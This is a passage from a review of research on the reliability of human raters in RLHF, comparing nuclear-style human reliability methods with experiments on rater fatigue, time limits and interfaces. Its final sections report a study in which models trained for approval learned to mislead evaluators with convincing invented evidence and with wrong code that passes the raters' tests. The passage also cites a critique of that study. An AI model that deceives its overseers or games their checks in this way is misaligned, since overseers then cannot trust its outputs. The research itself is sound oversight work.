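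These changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the reader tended to use the same sequence of labels but start each label a step earlier or later. Under SPAR-H, the reader's experience would have been a reason to expect few errors. The IDHEAS-ECA entry for ambiguous criteria is a better guide, although "error" is the wrong word for a task with no right answer. These changes come from one reader, so they can't show how most people behave.

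### Four kinds of inconsistent score

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for reasons behind such changes in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They then sorted the cases into four types:

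| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but must answer | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
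| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the subject but is undecided | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Research on non-attitudes goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same policy question months apart gave almost random answers. With constructed preferences, the rater does have reasons, but different ones come to mind on different occasions, so the same rater can find the noncommittal answer about Kanye balanced one day and evasive the next.

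HRA could help only with the four measurement artifacts, where a careful reader would have seen that the chatbot had failed. Longer deadlines and shorter shifts would not help raters score a greeting that has no correct score. A developer could instead remove the greeting or let raters say that they have no preference.

The 44 cases can't show how common each type is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also had to infer what raters were thinking. They matched ratings by prompt, answer and model, but not by the rest of the conversation. One rater gave "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips" 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The difference may reflect a non-attitude, or the tips may have been better in the conversation where the rater gave 100.

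### No opinion, or no attention?

The team also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people score how harmful a request to an AI would be. They chose three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

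The average for the three pairs hides large differences:

| Pair of requests | Scores over 30 points apart | Average scores for the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6 and 6 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48 and 49 |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 24% | 80 and 65 |

For the app, individual raters' scores swung widely, but the averages hardly changed because the swings canceled out, as random errors do. For the reactor, the scores favored one wording, and a larger panel would not have removed the difference. Raters may have been responding to a real distinction, since a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

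Ghafouri and colleagues dispute that inattention explains the inconsistency. PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters gave sensible scores to clear-cut requests. In PRISM, the type of inconsistency also depended on the content. Greetings produced only non-attitudes, while contested subjects mostly produced constructed preferences.

The argument about content is partly circular because the researchers considered the content when they assigned each case to a type, and they were unlikely to classify a greeting as a constructed preference. The attention checks are better evidence, but they mainly rule out people who clicked at random. Someone who skims will still see that a question about a banker's degree is harmless, but may miss a detail in a technical request.

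Attention can also lapse in raters who pass most of their attention checks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who sorted 200 pictures in one session, with ten attention checks mixed in. One person passed eight checks but became less accurate in the second half before partly recovering. Another, who passed six, was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate. These raters were chosen because their accuracy changed, so they show that such lapses happen but not how often.

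In IDHEAS-ECA, a person is more likely to miss something when the cue is faint or the material is hard, and fatigue multiplies that chance, so an HRA analyst would not have to choose between attention and inattention. The method would predict more errors with the app and the reactor than with the bankers. The data fit this prediction, but they also fit the idea that raters had no firm opinion about technical requests.

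### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test the effect of dropping raters who contradict themselves. They simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether each request was harmful, and report that removing the less consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

That figure may be too high. The paper's appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. If the set contains roughly 150 requests, the two counts together make up about 18.6%, and removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

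Removing the less consistent half of the raters makes the panel stricter, because the more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. The direction of this change matters more than its size. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise and that counting every rater equally gives too much weight to permissive, unstable judgments.

Their measure of inconsistency could also reflect careful judgment. It compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across a random selection of requests, and did not use repeated questions. Suppose one theme contains five requests ranging from mild to appalling. A discerning rater might score them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while a blunt one gives them all 100. The blunt rater would be the stricter of the two and would also count as more consistent. Dropping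 "inconsistent" raters could then remove some of the most careful ones. The researchers say that nobody yet knows whether such screening improves a reward model.

Screening people before they start looks even less promising. Age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between raters. The theme of the request accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the individual rater. This is roughly what we would expect from HRA, because most of its factors describe the task and the working conditions. But some themes may contain a wider range of requests, and the analysis had no information about how tired or hurried the raters were.

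Repeated questions would be a better basis for screening. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify a rater who answers at random but not to rank the others. A rater whose true consistency is 80% could easily give the same answer on 12 to 19 of 20 repeats, and so appear 60% to 95% consistent.

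Inconsistency in individual raters does less damage if the developer only needs a group average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the ratings into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a bias that most raters share would appear in both halves, so this result can't show that the group was right.

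### Do people get worse over months of work?

The strongest evidence against long-term decline comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed nearly nine million contributions from crowd workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. It focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took about five to seven hours. The busiest 1% of those describing images had worked an average of about 45 eight-hour days.

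Workers' accuracy barely changed between the start and end of their time on a task. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking them. By the end, workers took about 25% less time for each check. As in the Setswana project, people sped up, and the extra speed was not linked to worse work.

About 7% of the annotators describing images and 2% of those writing questions started taking shortcuts, producing text so generic that it could fit almost any picture. Their work still counted as correct, so accuracy records alone would not have shown the change.

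The workers had unusually good conditions, so these results are only weak evidence against the idea that fatigue causes errors. They had two and a half hours for most four-minute tasks and could stop whenever they liked. An analyst using SPAR-H would rate their available time as better than normal and would have no reason to rate them unfit for duty, so the method would predict steady work. HEART would predict only a small effect from monotony. Its multipliers for two hours of repetitive work come to about 1.2, which would raise an error rate of 12% to roughly 14%. If the workers had been tired enough to justify SPAR-H's multiplier of 5, the rate would have risen to about 40%, even with the correction that applies the multiplier to the odds, and Hata and colleagues would certainly have noticed an increase that large.

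The analysis could also hide short-term fatigue. It tracks each person from their first task to their last, often over several weeks, so it averages work done while tired with work done while rested. A rater whose work gets worse at the end of every session but recovers by the next day would appear stable.

To find out why quality was so steady, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 new workers. Workers had to get either 70% or 96% of the test questions right to have their work accepted, and only some could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant effect of either condition. Many people who fell short left instead of trying harder. Of the 267 who faced the higher standard and could see their score, 200 stopped once they dropped below it.

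Part of the stability therefore comes from which annotators stay. The Setswana students had a fixed set of tweets to finish, and leaving would have been harder for them than for anonymous crowd workers. Contractors who rate AI outputs probably fall in between, depending on how much they need the work.

In the crowd study, a person's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy near the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for assuming that everyone was average. A short sample of work can therefore help with screening, whereas a questionnaire about personal traits revealed almost nothing about consistency in PluriHarms. The prediction might not hold for preference comparisons, where the right answer is often less clear than whether a picture shows a zebra.

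### When the standard moves

Raters can change their standards without being tired. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They favored long answers with many references, including some whose references were irrelevant or did not work. In the last round, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but then gave a speculative list of changes that UNESCO had made in the field. None of the evaluators objected to the list.

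Oliveira and colleagues argue that evaluators came to rely more on surface features as the tasks grew denser. It is hard to tell whether their standards slipped, because the first round used detailed scoring criteria and questions about real events, while the last asked evaluators to report errors in answers to deliberately misleading questions. The number of questions also fell from ten to six, so a growing workload is unlikely to explain the change. IDHEAS-ECA would have predicted errors in the last round from the misleading information alone, even for evaluators who had just started.

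The mix of items can also shift a rater's standard. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people sorting dots into blue and purple began to call some purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. Feedback can reverse the effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that people who are told whether each answer was right tend to become more reluctant to report something rare. In an online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that a run with feedback in which target cases were rare made people more cautious in the next run too.

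Raters of AI outputs seldom learn whether they were right, so they may resemble the people sorting dots. As a model improves and its serious mistakes become rare, raters might start marking down answers they would once have accepted. The developer would then see a stable rate of bad answers and conclude that the model had stopped improving. None of SPAR-H's eight factors directly covers this problem, which can affect a rested rater with plenty of time and an easy task.

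Choosing items carefully can reduce the risk of such a shift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers mark uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. The researchers saw the items in random order, without knowing which papers they came from, and labeled the first two batches on different days. The second batch favored papers from 2026. Because the mix of items can change how readily people apply a label, the team kept some uses from 2019, which the researchers almost never found annoying. A developer could also repeat some items from an earlier batch to check whether a rater's standard had moved.

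### Why logs can't settle the cause

Random order keeps hard items from clustering at the end of a session, so if accuracy still falls, item difficulty is probably not the cause. But by the hundredth item a rater is both more tired and more practiced, and has had more time to discover shortcuts, so position in the sequence does not measure fatigue alone. Practice can offset fatigue, so steady accuracy does not prove that fatigue has no effect.

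Most logs also omit the conditions that an HRA analyst would want to rate. A timestamp shows when someone clicked, but not whether they had slept, what deadline they faced, or whether they spent the previous 20 seconds reading the tweet or doing something else. The Setswana team had to use the university calendar as a proxy for stress. The calendar could help explain why all three students might have been busy in April, but not which of them was struggling on a particular day.

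Voluntary breaks can also hide fatigue, because people choose when to stop. Suppose that raters normally make errors 10% of the time, and that after two hours the rate doubles for half of them. If those raters log off when they notice they are tired, the recorded error rate stays at 10% however long the session lasts. If a company used this record to justify compulsory four-hour shifts, the same raters doing the same work would have an error rate of 15% in the last two hours.

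## Experiments on time limits, breaks, difficulty and interfaces in labeling

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the conditions themselves. For instance, if they assign time limits at random, more careful raters can't choose longer ones. Few experiments have used preference comparisons, so much of the evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as sorting tweets or deciding whether a document is relevant to a search.

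Labelers in these experiments were often wrong 20% to 40% of the time, and applying HRA's larger multipliers to error rates that high can give results above 100%. Comparing odds, as SPAR-H's correction does, avoids this problem. If a condition raises the error rate from 20% to 33%, the odds of error rise from 0.25 to about 0.5, an odds multiplier of about 2.

### Item order, memory and breaks

Pandey and colleagues, who separate slips from mistakes, tested whether people slip more often on a category they have not seen for a while. They paid crowd workers to sort sequences of about 20 tweets about hurricanes. Three tweets in each sequence described people affected by the storm. In one version, two of these came near the start and the third at the end, after a long run of other tweets. The team rotated the three tweets through the three positions so that one unusually hard tweet could not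 explain the result.

The 44 workers who saw this version mislabeled the first of the three tweets 32% of the time, the second 18% and the last 48%. The odds of an error on the last tweet were 2.8 times as high as the average for the first two. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the increase after only 20 tweets. Another 38 workers saw tweets from the same category at even intervals, and their error rates were 13%, 25% and 18%.

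The statistical test probably understates the first result. According to the paper's method section, the test compared errors on either of the first two tweets with errors on the last, so workers had two chances to make an error early and only one at the end. The difference was still significant (p = 0.03). With even intervals, the same imbalance could make workers seem to be learning when they were not, and that result was not significant (p = 0.07).

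Pandey and colleagues describe the forgetting with a formula:

P(error) = γ / (1 + e^(−αt + λ))

Here t is the number of items since the labeler last saw the category, γ is the highest error rate that forgetting can produce, and α and λ set how quickly the error rate approaches that maximum. With the values the team estimated from the crowd workers' errors (γ = 0.75, α = 0.0434, λ = 0.9025), the formula gives an error rate of 22% with no gap, 29% after ten items and 59% after 50. The fit is loose, since for a gap of about 15 items, like the long one in the experiment, the formula gives 33% instead of the measured 48%.

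The team also had three graduate students label 800 tweets and again found fewer correct labels after longer gaps, though very long gaps were rare. All three students had worked with such data for more than six months, which would count as normal experience under SPAR-H.

As a remedy, Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that chooses which tweets to show next and holds back tweets from any category that has become too common. In simulations of three hurricanes, the program improved the classifier when the simulated labeler forgot categories, and made little difference when the labeler never erred. This shows that the program works if people forget as the formula assumes.

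SPAR-H has no factor for the order of items, so it would have predicted no difference between the two sequences. The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. These workers missed a category that had become rare, whereas people sorting colored dots began to see the rare color in dots of other colors. A developer whose model seldom makes dangerous mistakes therefore can't tell in advance whether raters will become too lenient or too strict. Inserting examples with known labels at intervals would help in either case, because they would remind raters of the category and show the direction of their errors.

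None of these experiments tested breaks. Pandey and colleagues list pauses, workload and stress as subjects for future work, and the other teams did not vary time on shift or the mix of tasks. The large gap between SPAR-H's and HEART's multipliers for tiredness therefore remains unresolved.

### Time limits

Shorter time limits have not consistently harmed labels, and in one case they helped. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search, with and without time limits. Limits improved agreement with expert judgments, and the best results came at 25 to 30 seconds per document. One possible reason is that a limit discourages workers from multitasking. SPAR-H can't represent this improvement, because in SPAR-H less time never lowers the chance of error.

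In a laboratory study, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (2018), Rahbariasl asked 48 people, nearly all students, to judge the relevance of 120 documents each. Half of the documents were relevant. When time ran out, the document disappeared, but the participant still had to answer.

| Limit | Average time used | Ran out of time | Accuracy | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted |
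|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 18% | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 7% | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 2% | 72% | 64% | 23% |

The small difference in accuracy was not significant, but the rise in irrelevant documents accepted was highly significant. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, helps explain how both can be true. It separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the readiness to say "yes". The usual measure of ability is

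d′ = z(rate of correct "yes" answers) − z(rate of false "yes" answers)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The averages in the table give a d′ of about 1.0 with the 15-second limit and 1.1 with the 60-second limit, so ability hardly changed. Hurried participants mainly became readier to call a document relevant. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss this shift, even though it makes errors more systematic.

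SPAR-H would have predicted far more harm from a 15-second limit. Participants given 60 seconds for a full document used 21 on average, so an analyst could rate 15 seconds as inadequate time, which SPAR-H treats as certain failure. If everyone had failed and guessed, accuracy would have been 50%. Participants judged full documents correctly 69% of the time with 15 seconds and 72% with 60, so the shorter limit multiplied the odds of error by about 1.2. SPAR-H's multiplier is 10 even for the milder rating of barely adequate time.

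*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) reports an experiment with 60 participants and the same six combinations of time limit and document length. It also reports no significant loss of quality at 15 seconds. The designs are so similar that the two studies should probably count as one piece of evidence.

These results may not carry over to long answers or code. A reader can often tell from the first paragraph whether an article is about bear attacks, so missing the rest does little harm, but a program's only bug may be on line 150. The harm from a time limit therefore depends on where the decisive information is and how quickly a person can find it, as well as on the ratio of time needed to time available.

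### Labeling at ten pictures a second

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, tested much faster labeling. They argued that when platforms refuse to pay for errors, workers slow down and examine even obvious items closely. In their experiments, workers watched a stream of pictures, each visible for a tenth of a second, and pressed the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The researchers told workers in the instructions that they would miss some.

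People react too slowly for this to work directly, since several more pictures go by before they press. So the researchers modeled the delay as a bell curve and estimated which recent picture each press was meant for. They also showed the pictures to each worker in a different random order.

Much of the method's accuracy comes from shuffling the pictures for each worker. Suppose that each press marks four pictures as possible dogs, and that a worker presses five times in a stream of 100. A picture without a dog then has about a 20% chance of being marked by one worker. The chance that all five workers mark it is only about 0.03%, because different pictures surround it each time. A picture with a dog is marked whenever a worker notices the dog.

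Five workers who each spent a tenth of a second per picture matched the precision of a majority vote among three workers who took 1.7 seconds each. With both methods, 97% of the pictures labeled positive were actually positive. The faster method cut total worker time per picture from 5.1 seconds to 0.5, and a questionnaire showed no measurable increase in mental workload.

An analyst using SPAR-H would have predicted that each worker was certain to fail, and individual workers did make many errors. The shuffling kept those errors nearly independent, so pooling could remove them. HRA analysts would call this recovery with low dependence, and a developer can design for it.

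Krishna and colleagues were willing to miss some dogs because more pictures are easy to find. Misses matter more for preference data, where a developer may need a verdict on every pair, and nobody can compare two essays in a tenth of a second. Shuffling would still be useful at normal speed, because an error caused by the previous pair is less likely to recur across the panel if each rater sees the pairs in a different order.

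### Response time as a measure of preference strength

HRA treats time as a condition that affects errors. Some recent work on reward models instead treats the time a rater takes as evidence of how strong the preference is. This work uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence tends to reach a boundary sooner when the difference between the options is larger.

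*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at +½ and −½ and lets the evidence drift at a speed d, the difference between the two answers' rewards. Standard results for this process then give

P(choosing the better answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

average time = tanh(d/2) / (2d)

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 toward 1. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models already use. The second adds information that choices lack:

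| Difference in reward (d) | Choose the better answer | Average time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |

As the difference d rises from 3 to 5, the choices barely change but the average time falls by about a third. If each choice counts as +½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average time equals d exactly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses this to adapt a reward model to new raters from a few examples, and proves that choices alone are not always enough.

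Two earlier papers also use response times, but differently. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) trains on choices and times together, with a penalty designed to keep small errors in modeling the times from biasing the estimated rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses times only as a proxy for preference strength, without modeling their full distribution.

But people also answer quickly for reasons other than a strong preference. Suppose a deadline makes a rater settle for half as much evidence, which moves the boundaries to +¼ and −¼. For a difference of 1, the rater now picks the better answer 62% of the time instead of 73%, and takes about a quarter as long. A developer who assumed the original boundaries would calculate a difference of 2, so the reward model would treat the preference as twice as strong even though the rater had become less accurate.

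Reading time also distorts labeling times, because a rater may spend a minute reading and two seconds deciding. In the Setswana labeling project, the students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others, although close cases should take longer. Comparing times only within one rater's session, and only between texts of similar length, would remove some of these distortions. Recording deadlines and interruptions would help with the rest, and HRA at least provides a list of what to record.

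### Length and closeness

Rahbariasl's participants saw half of their documents in full and half as paragraph-long excerpts. They judged 70% of the full documents and 72% of the excerpts correctly, a difference that was not significant. Excerpts took an average of 10.6 seconds to judge, and full documents took 14.9. The clearest benefit of excerpts was that participants identified 68% of the relevant documents, compared with 63% when they saw the full text (p = 0.03).

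Showing raters the full-length text therefore multiplied the odds of error by about 1.1, compared with SPAR-H's multipliers of 2 for moderate complexity and 5 for high complexity. Even 1.1 may be too high for ordinary work, because the program that chose the excerpts had learned from the official relevance judgments, which also served as the answer key. A developer collecting new ratings would not have such judgments to train on.

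How close the two answers are in quality probably matters more than length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reducing the difference in reward from 3 to 1 raises the share of people who choose the worse answer from 5% to 27%. This multiplies the odds of choosing the worse answer by 7.4, which is more than SPAR-H's multiplier for high complexity, but the 7.4 comes from the formula rather than from measurement. The small study of people who repeated their comparisons after three days also suggests that closeness matters, but the evidence is weak.

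Errors on close pairs also do less harm, because the chosen answer is only slightly worse than the other. In a reactor, the consequences of an error do not usually shrink as the decision gets harder. An analyst who gave every close pair a high complexity rating would correctly predict many wrong labels but could overestimate the damage to the reward model.

### Breaking answers into claims

A rater who compares two long answers has to find the matching parts, remember them and work out how they differ. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that does some of this work in *DxHF*. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface fades claims that are less relevant to the user's question and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the full text.

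The team tested the new interface with 160 people, each of whom judged five pairs with it and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy was 66.3% with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one (p = 0.03). Among the 138 people who were not always fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average.

This is the most direct test of an HRA factor on preference comparisons, and the improvement was modest. The odds of a wrong label were 1.2 times as high with the ordinary interface as with the improved one. If failed judgments are coin flips, the failure rate is twice the rate of wrong labels, or about 77% with the ordinary interface and 67% with the improved one. The ordinary interface then multiplies the odds of failure by 1.6, which is close to the weights of 1.5 and 2 that IDHEAS-ECA gives for scattered information and far below the 10 that SPAR-H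 gives for a poor interface.

The estimate is uncertain for several reasons. All 160 people judged the same ten pairs, so one or two pairs that suited the interface could account for much of the gain. The answer key consisted of crowd workers' earlier choices in a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, so "accuracy" means agreement with other crowd workers. The answers being judged came from models of that time, and the team removed pairs that called for specialist knowledge, so the study can't show how well the interface would work on long technical answers from current models.

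A follow-up test of the interface's parts had too few judgments to distinguish their effects. Thirty-six people judged three pairs with each version, for 108 judgments per version. Raters were right 72 times with the full interface, 71 times without the links and 68 times without the fading, though they found the full version more useful.

The interface could also create errors that raters share. One AI model chooses the claims for everyone, so a claim that it drops or rewords wrongly can mislead the whole panel. For example, if the list of claims repeated the program's false comment about refunds, every rater would see the comment a second time in an official-looking box. Shi and colleagues found that the interface brought people's choices closer to the consensus, and they recognize that the model could introduce its own bias. They tried to limit this bias by keeping the claims faithful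 to the original wording.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide its tone and coherence. Some participants found the extra information distracting for simple questions and preferred the ordinary layout, while many liked the new layout for complicated questions. A follow-up, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), lets raters collapse the claims to read the text or expand them for a side-by-side comparison.

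### Training raters and rewording the question

Even a careful rater's choices can produce an inaccurate reward model if the developer misunderstands what those choices mean. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

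Raters might prefer the stretch that earned more points (partial return) or the one where the driver's decisions fell less short of the best possible ones (regret). A driver who stops for coins can earn more over a few moves than one who makes better decisions and heads for the goal. If the training formula assumes one standard and raters use the other, the formula models their choices incorrectly.

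The team tried several ways of moving people toward each standard:

| Change | People per group | Shift toward points earned? | Shift toward quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each stretch | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to work it out themselves | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Give the same training, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

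The first change is only a proof of concept, because developers don't know the figures in advance in practice. The last is the easiest to make, since it only replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with an element of chance, a third wording ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") moved people significantly toward a different standard from the one the team intended, so developers should test a new question before they rely on it.

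Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the one clear failure. Regret is hard to calculate, and these participants had to learn how to calculate it and then learn a second game. They reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to count points. There was also less room for improvement, because people with no special training already judged mostly by regret. Giving half of the participants a rest before the second game could help distinguish between these explanations.

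The significance tests also appear to treat each choice as an independent observation. Ten people making 50 choices each provide much less information than 500 people making one each, so the smaller groups' results are less certain than their p-values suggest.

The changes mostly led to better reward models. In the original game, however, people trained to count points followed the rule more closely, but the reward model trained on their choices performed worse than one trained on ordinary choices. The team attributes this to a weakness in what partial return can reveal about rewards. By HRA's standards, these raters had improved because they departed from the prescribed procedure less often, but the system as a whole got worse.

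HRA predicts the general direction of these results, because its error estimates rise when procedures are missing or ambiguous. The effect sizes can't be compared, because the experiments mainly measure how well each formula predicts people's choices, which does not translate into an error rate. An analyst following the NRC's practice would have to give such evidence the placeholder weight of 1.2.

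### What raters believe about the model

Raters may also judge an action by what they expect the AI to do next. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good route only for an excellent driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such expectations change people's preferences about a simulated self-driving car.

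One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. Of 259 people, 146 passed the quality checks, and the team analyzed 46 from each group.

People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on hesitant raters is unknown.

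SPAR-H has no factor for raters' beliefs about how well the car will drive. The closest match in IDHEAS-ECA is its entry for a mistaken picture of the situation, but to use it, an analyst must know which picture is mistaken. Here the right belief depends on how well the car will drive after training, which nobody knows while the ratings are being collected. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the model's known limits, or periodically showing them its latest behavior as they work. They add that raters may need technical knowledge to use this information.

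### How the predictions compare with the measurements

The figures in the third column are odds multipliers unless the entry says otherwise.

| Factor | HRA prediction | Measured effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long gap since a category last appeared | No factor in SPAR-H | 2.8 (Pandey and colleagues) | Limited: 44 workers, one category |
| Fatigue and breaks | SPAR-H 5 for degraded fitness; HEART 1.1 for disrupted sleep | No size measured; fatigue is one possible reason that training failed to carry over (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Very weak: nobody varied breaks |
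| Time limit | SPAR-H 10 if barely adequate, certain failure if inadequate | 1.1 for 15 seconds against 60, with more false "yes" answers (Rahbariasl); limits improved quality in crowd work (Maddalena and colleagues) | Fair for judging relevance; untested on preference comparisons |
| A tenth of a second per picture | Certain failure for each worker | Same precision as slow work after pooling five workers (Krishna and colleagues) | Good for simple pictures; little bearing on long texts |
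| Length | SPAR-H 2 or 5 for complexity | 1.1 for full documents against excerpts (Rahbariasl) | Fair, but the answer key helped to choose the excerpts |
| Closeness of the two answers | SPAR-H 2 or 5 for complexity | No experimental size; the Bradley-Terry formula implies 7.4 when the difference falls from 3 to 1 | Weak: mainly theory |
| Expertise required | A factor in every method | Not varied in these experiments | None |
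| Ordinary interface against one that lists claims | SPAR-H 10 for a poor interface; IDHEAS-ECA 1.5 to 2 for scattered information | 1.2, or 1.6 if failed judgments are guesses (Shi and colleagues) | Fair: 160 people but only ten pairs |
| Training and wording of the question | SPAR-H 50 for missing procedures; IDHEAS-ECA 5 for ambiguous ones | Choices usually moved in the intended direction, but no error rate (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Limited: mostly 9 or 10 people per group |
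| Beliefs about the model | No factor in SPAR-H; 0.026 in IDHEAS-ECA for a mistaken picture | A small shift toward caution, with no error rate (Dandekar and colleagues) | Fair: 46 people per group, confident answers only |

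## Experiments with people checking models that know more than they do

The labeling experiments mostly changed people's working conditions rather than the material they labeled. In some research on scalable oversight, raters keep the same screen, pay and deadline, but the answers they check become harder to judge. If their errors increase, a method based only on working conditions cannot explain why.

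### A model that learned to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's work from before and after training for human approval. In one task, 35 freelancers saw a long text, a question about it with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

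For the reading task, the team trained one model to score highly on a reward model built from earlier judgments of such arguments, and another to score highly on a reward model built from people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, the team replaced the human rater with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

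| Task and source of reward | Rating errors before | Rating errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the odds of a rating error rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

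Laziness can't explain it either. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both times. On the programs they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The training changed the outputs. Before it, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending A and end by defending B. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but after the training some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The code was also more tangled, so raters who could not follow it had to rely on those tests.

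An analyst using SPAR-H would have rated time, stress, experience and the interface the same before and after, and so predicted no change. An analyst who had read the new programs might have raised complexity to moderate, which has a multiplier of 2. That is close to the measured 1.8 for programs, but it would not have shown that the extra errors came largely from approving bad work.

A deeper problem for HRA is that a model in training can adapt to whatever its raters check, whereas a badly placed gauge does not become harder to read as operators learn to read it. If a developer gave raters time to run five tests instead of two, further training could favor programs that pass those five and fail a sixth. The raters' error probability would then depend on how long the model had trained against them, as well as on the task and the conditions.

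### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code behind these results and found that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages at all, so training could teach a model to sound right but not to answer correctly.

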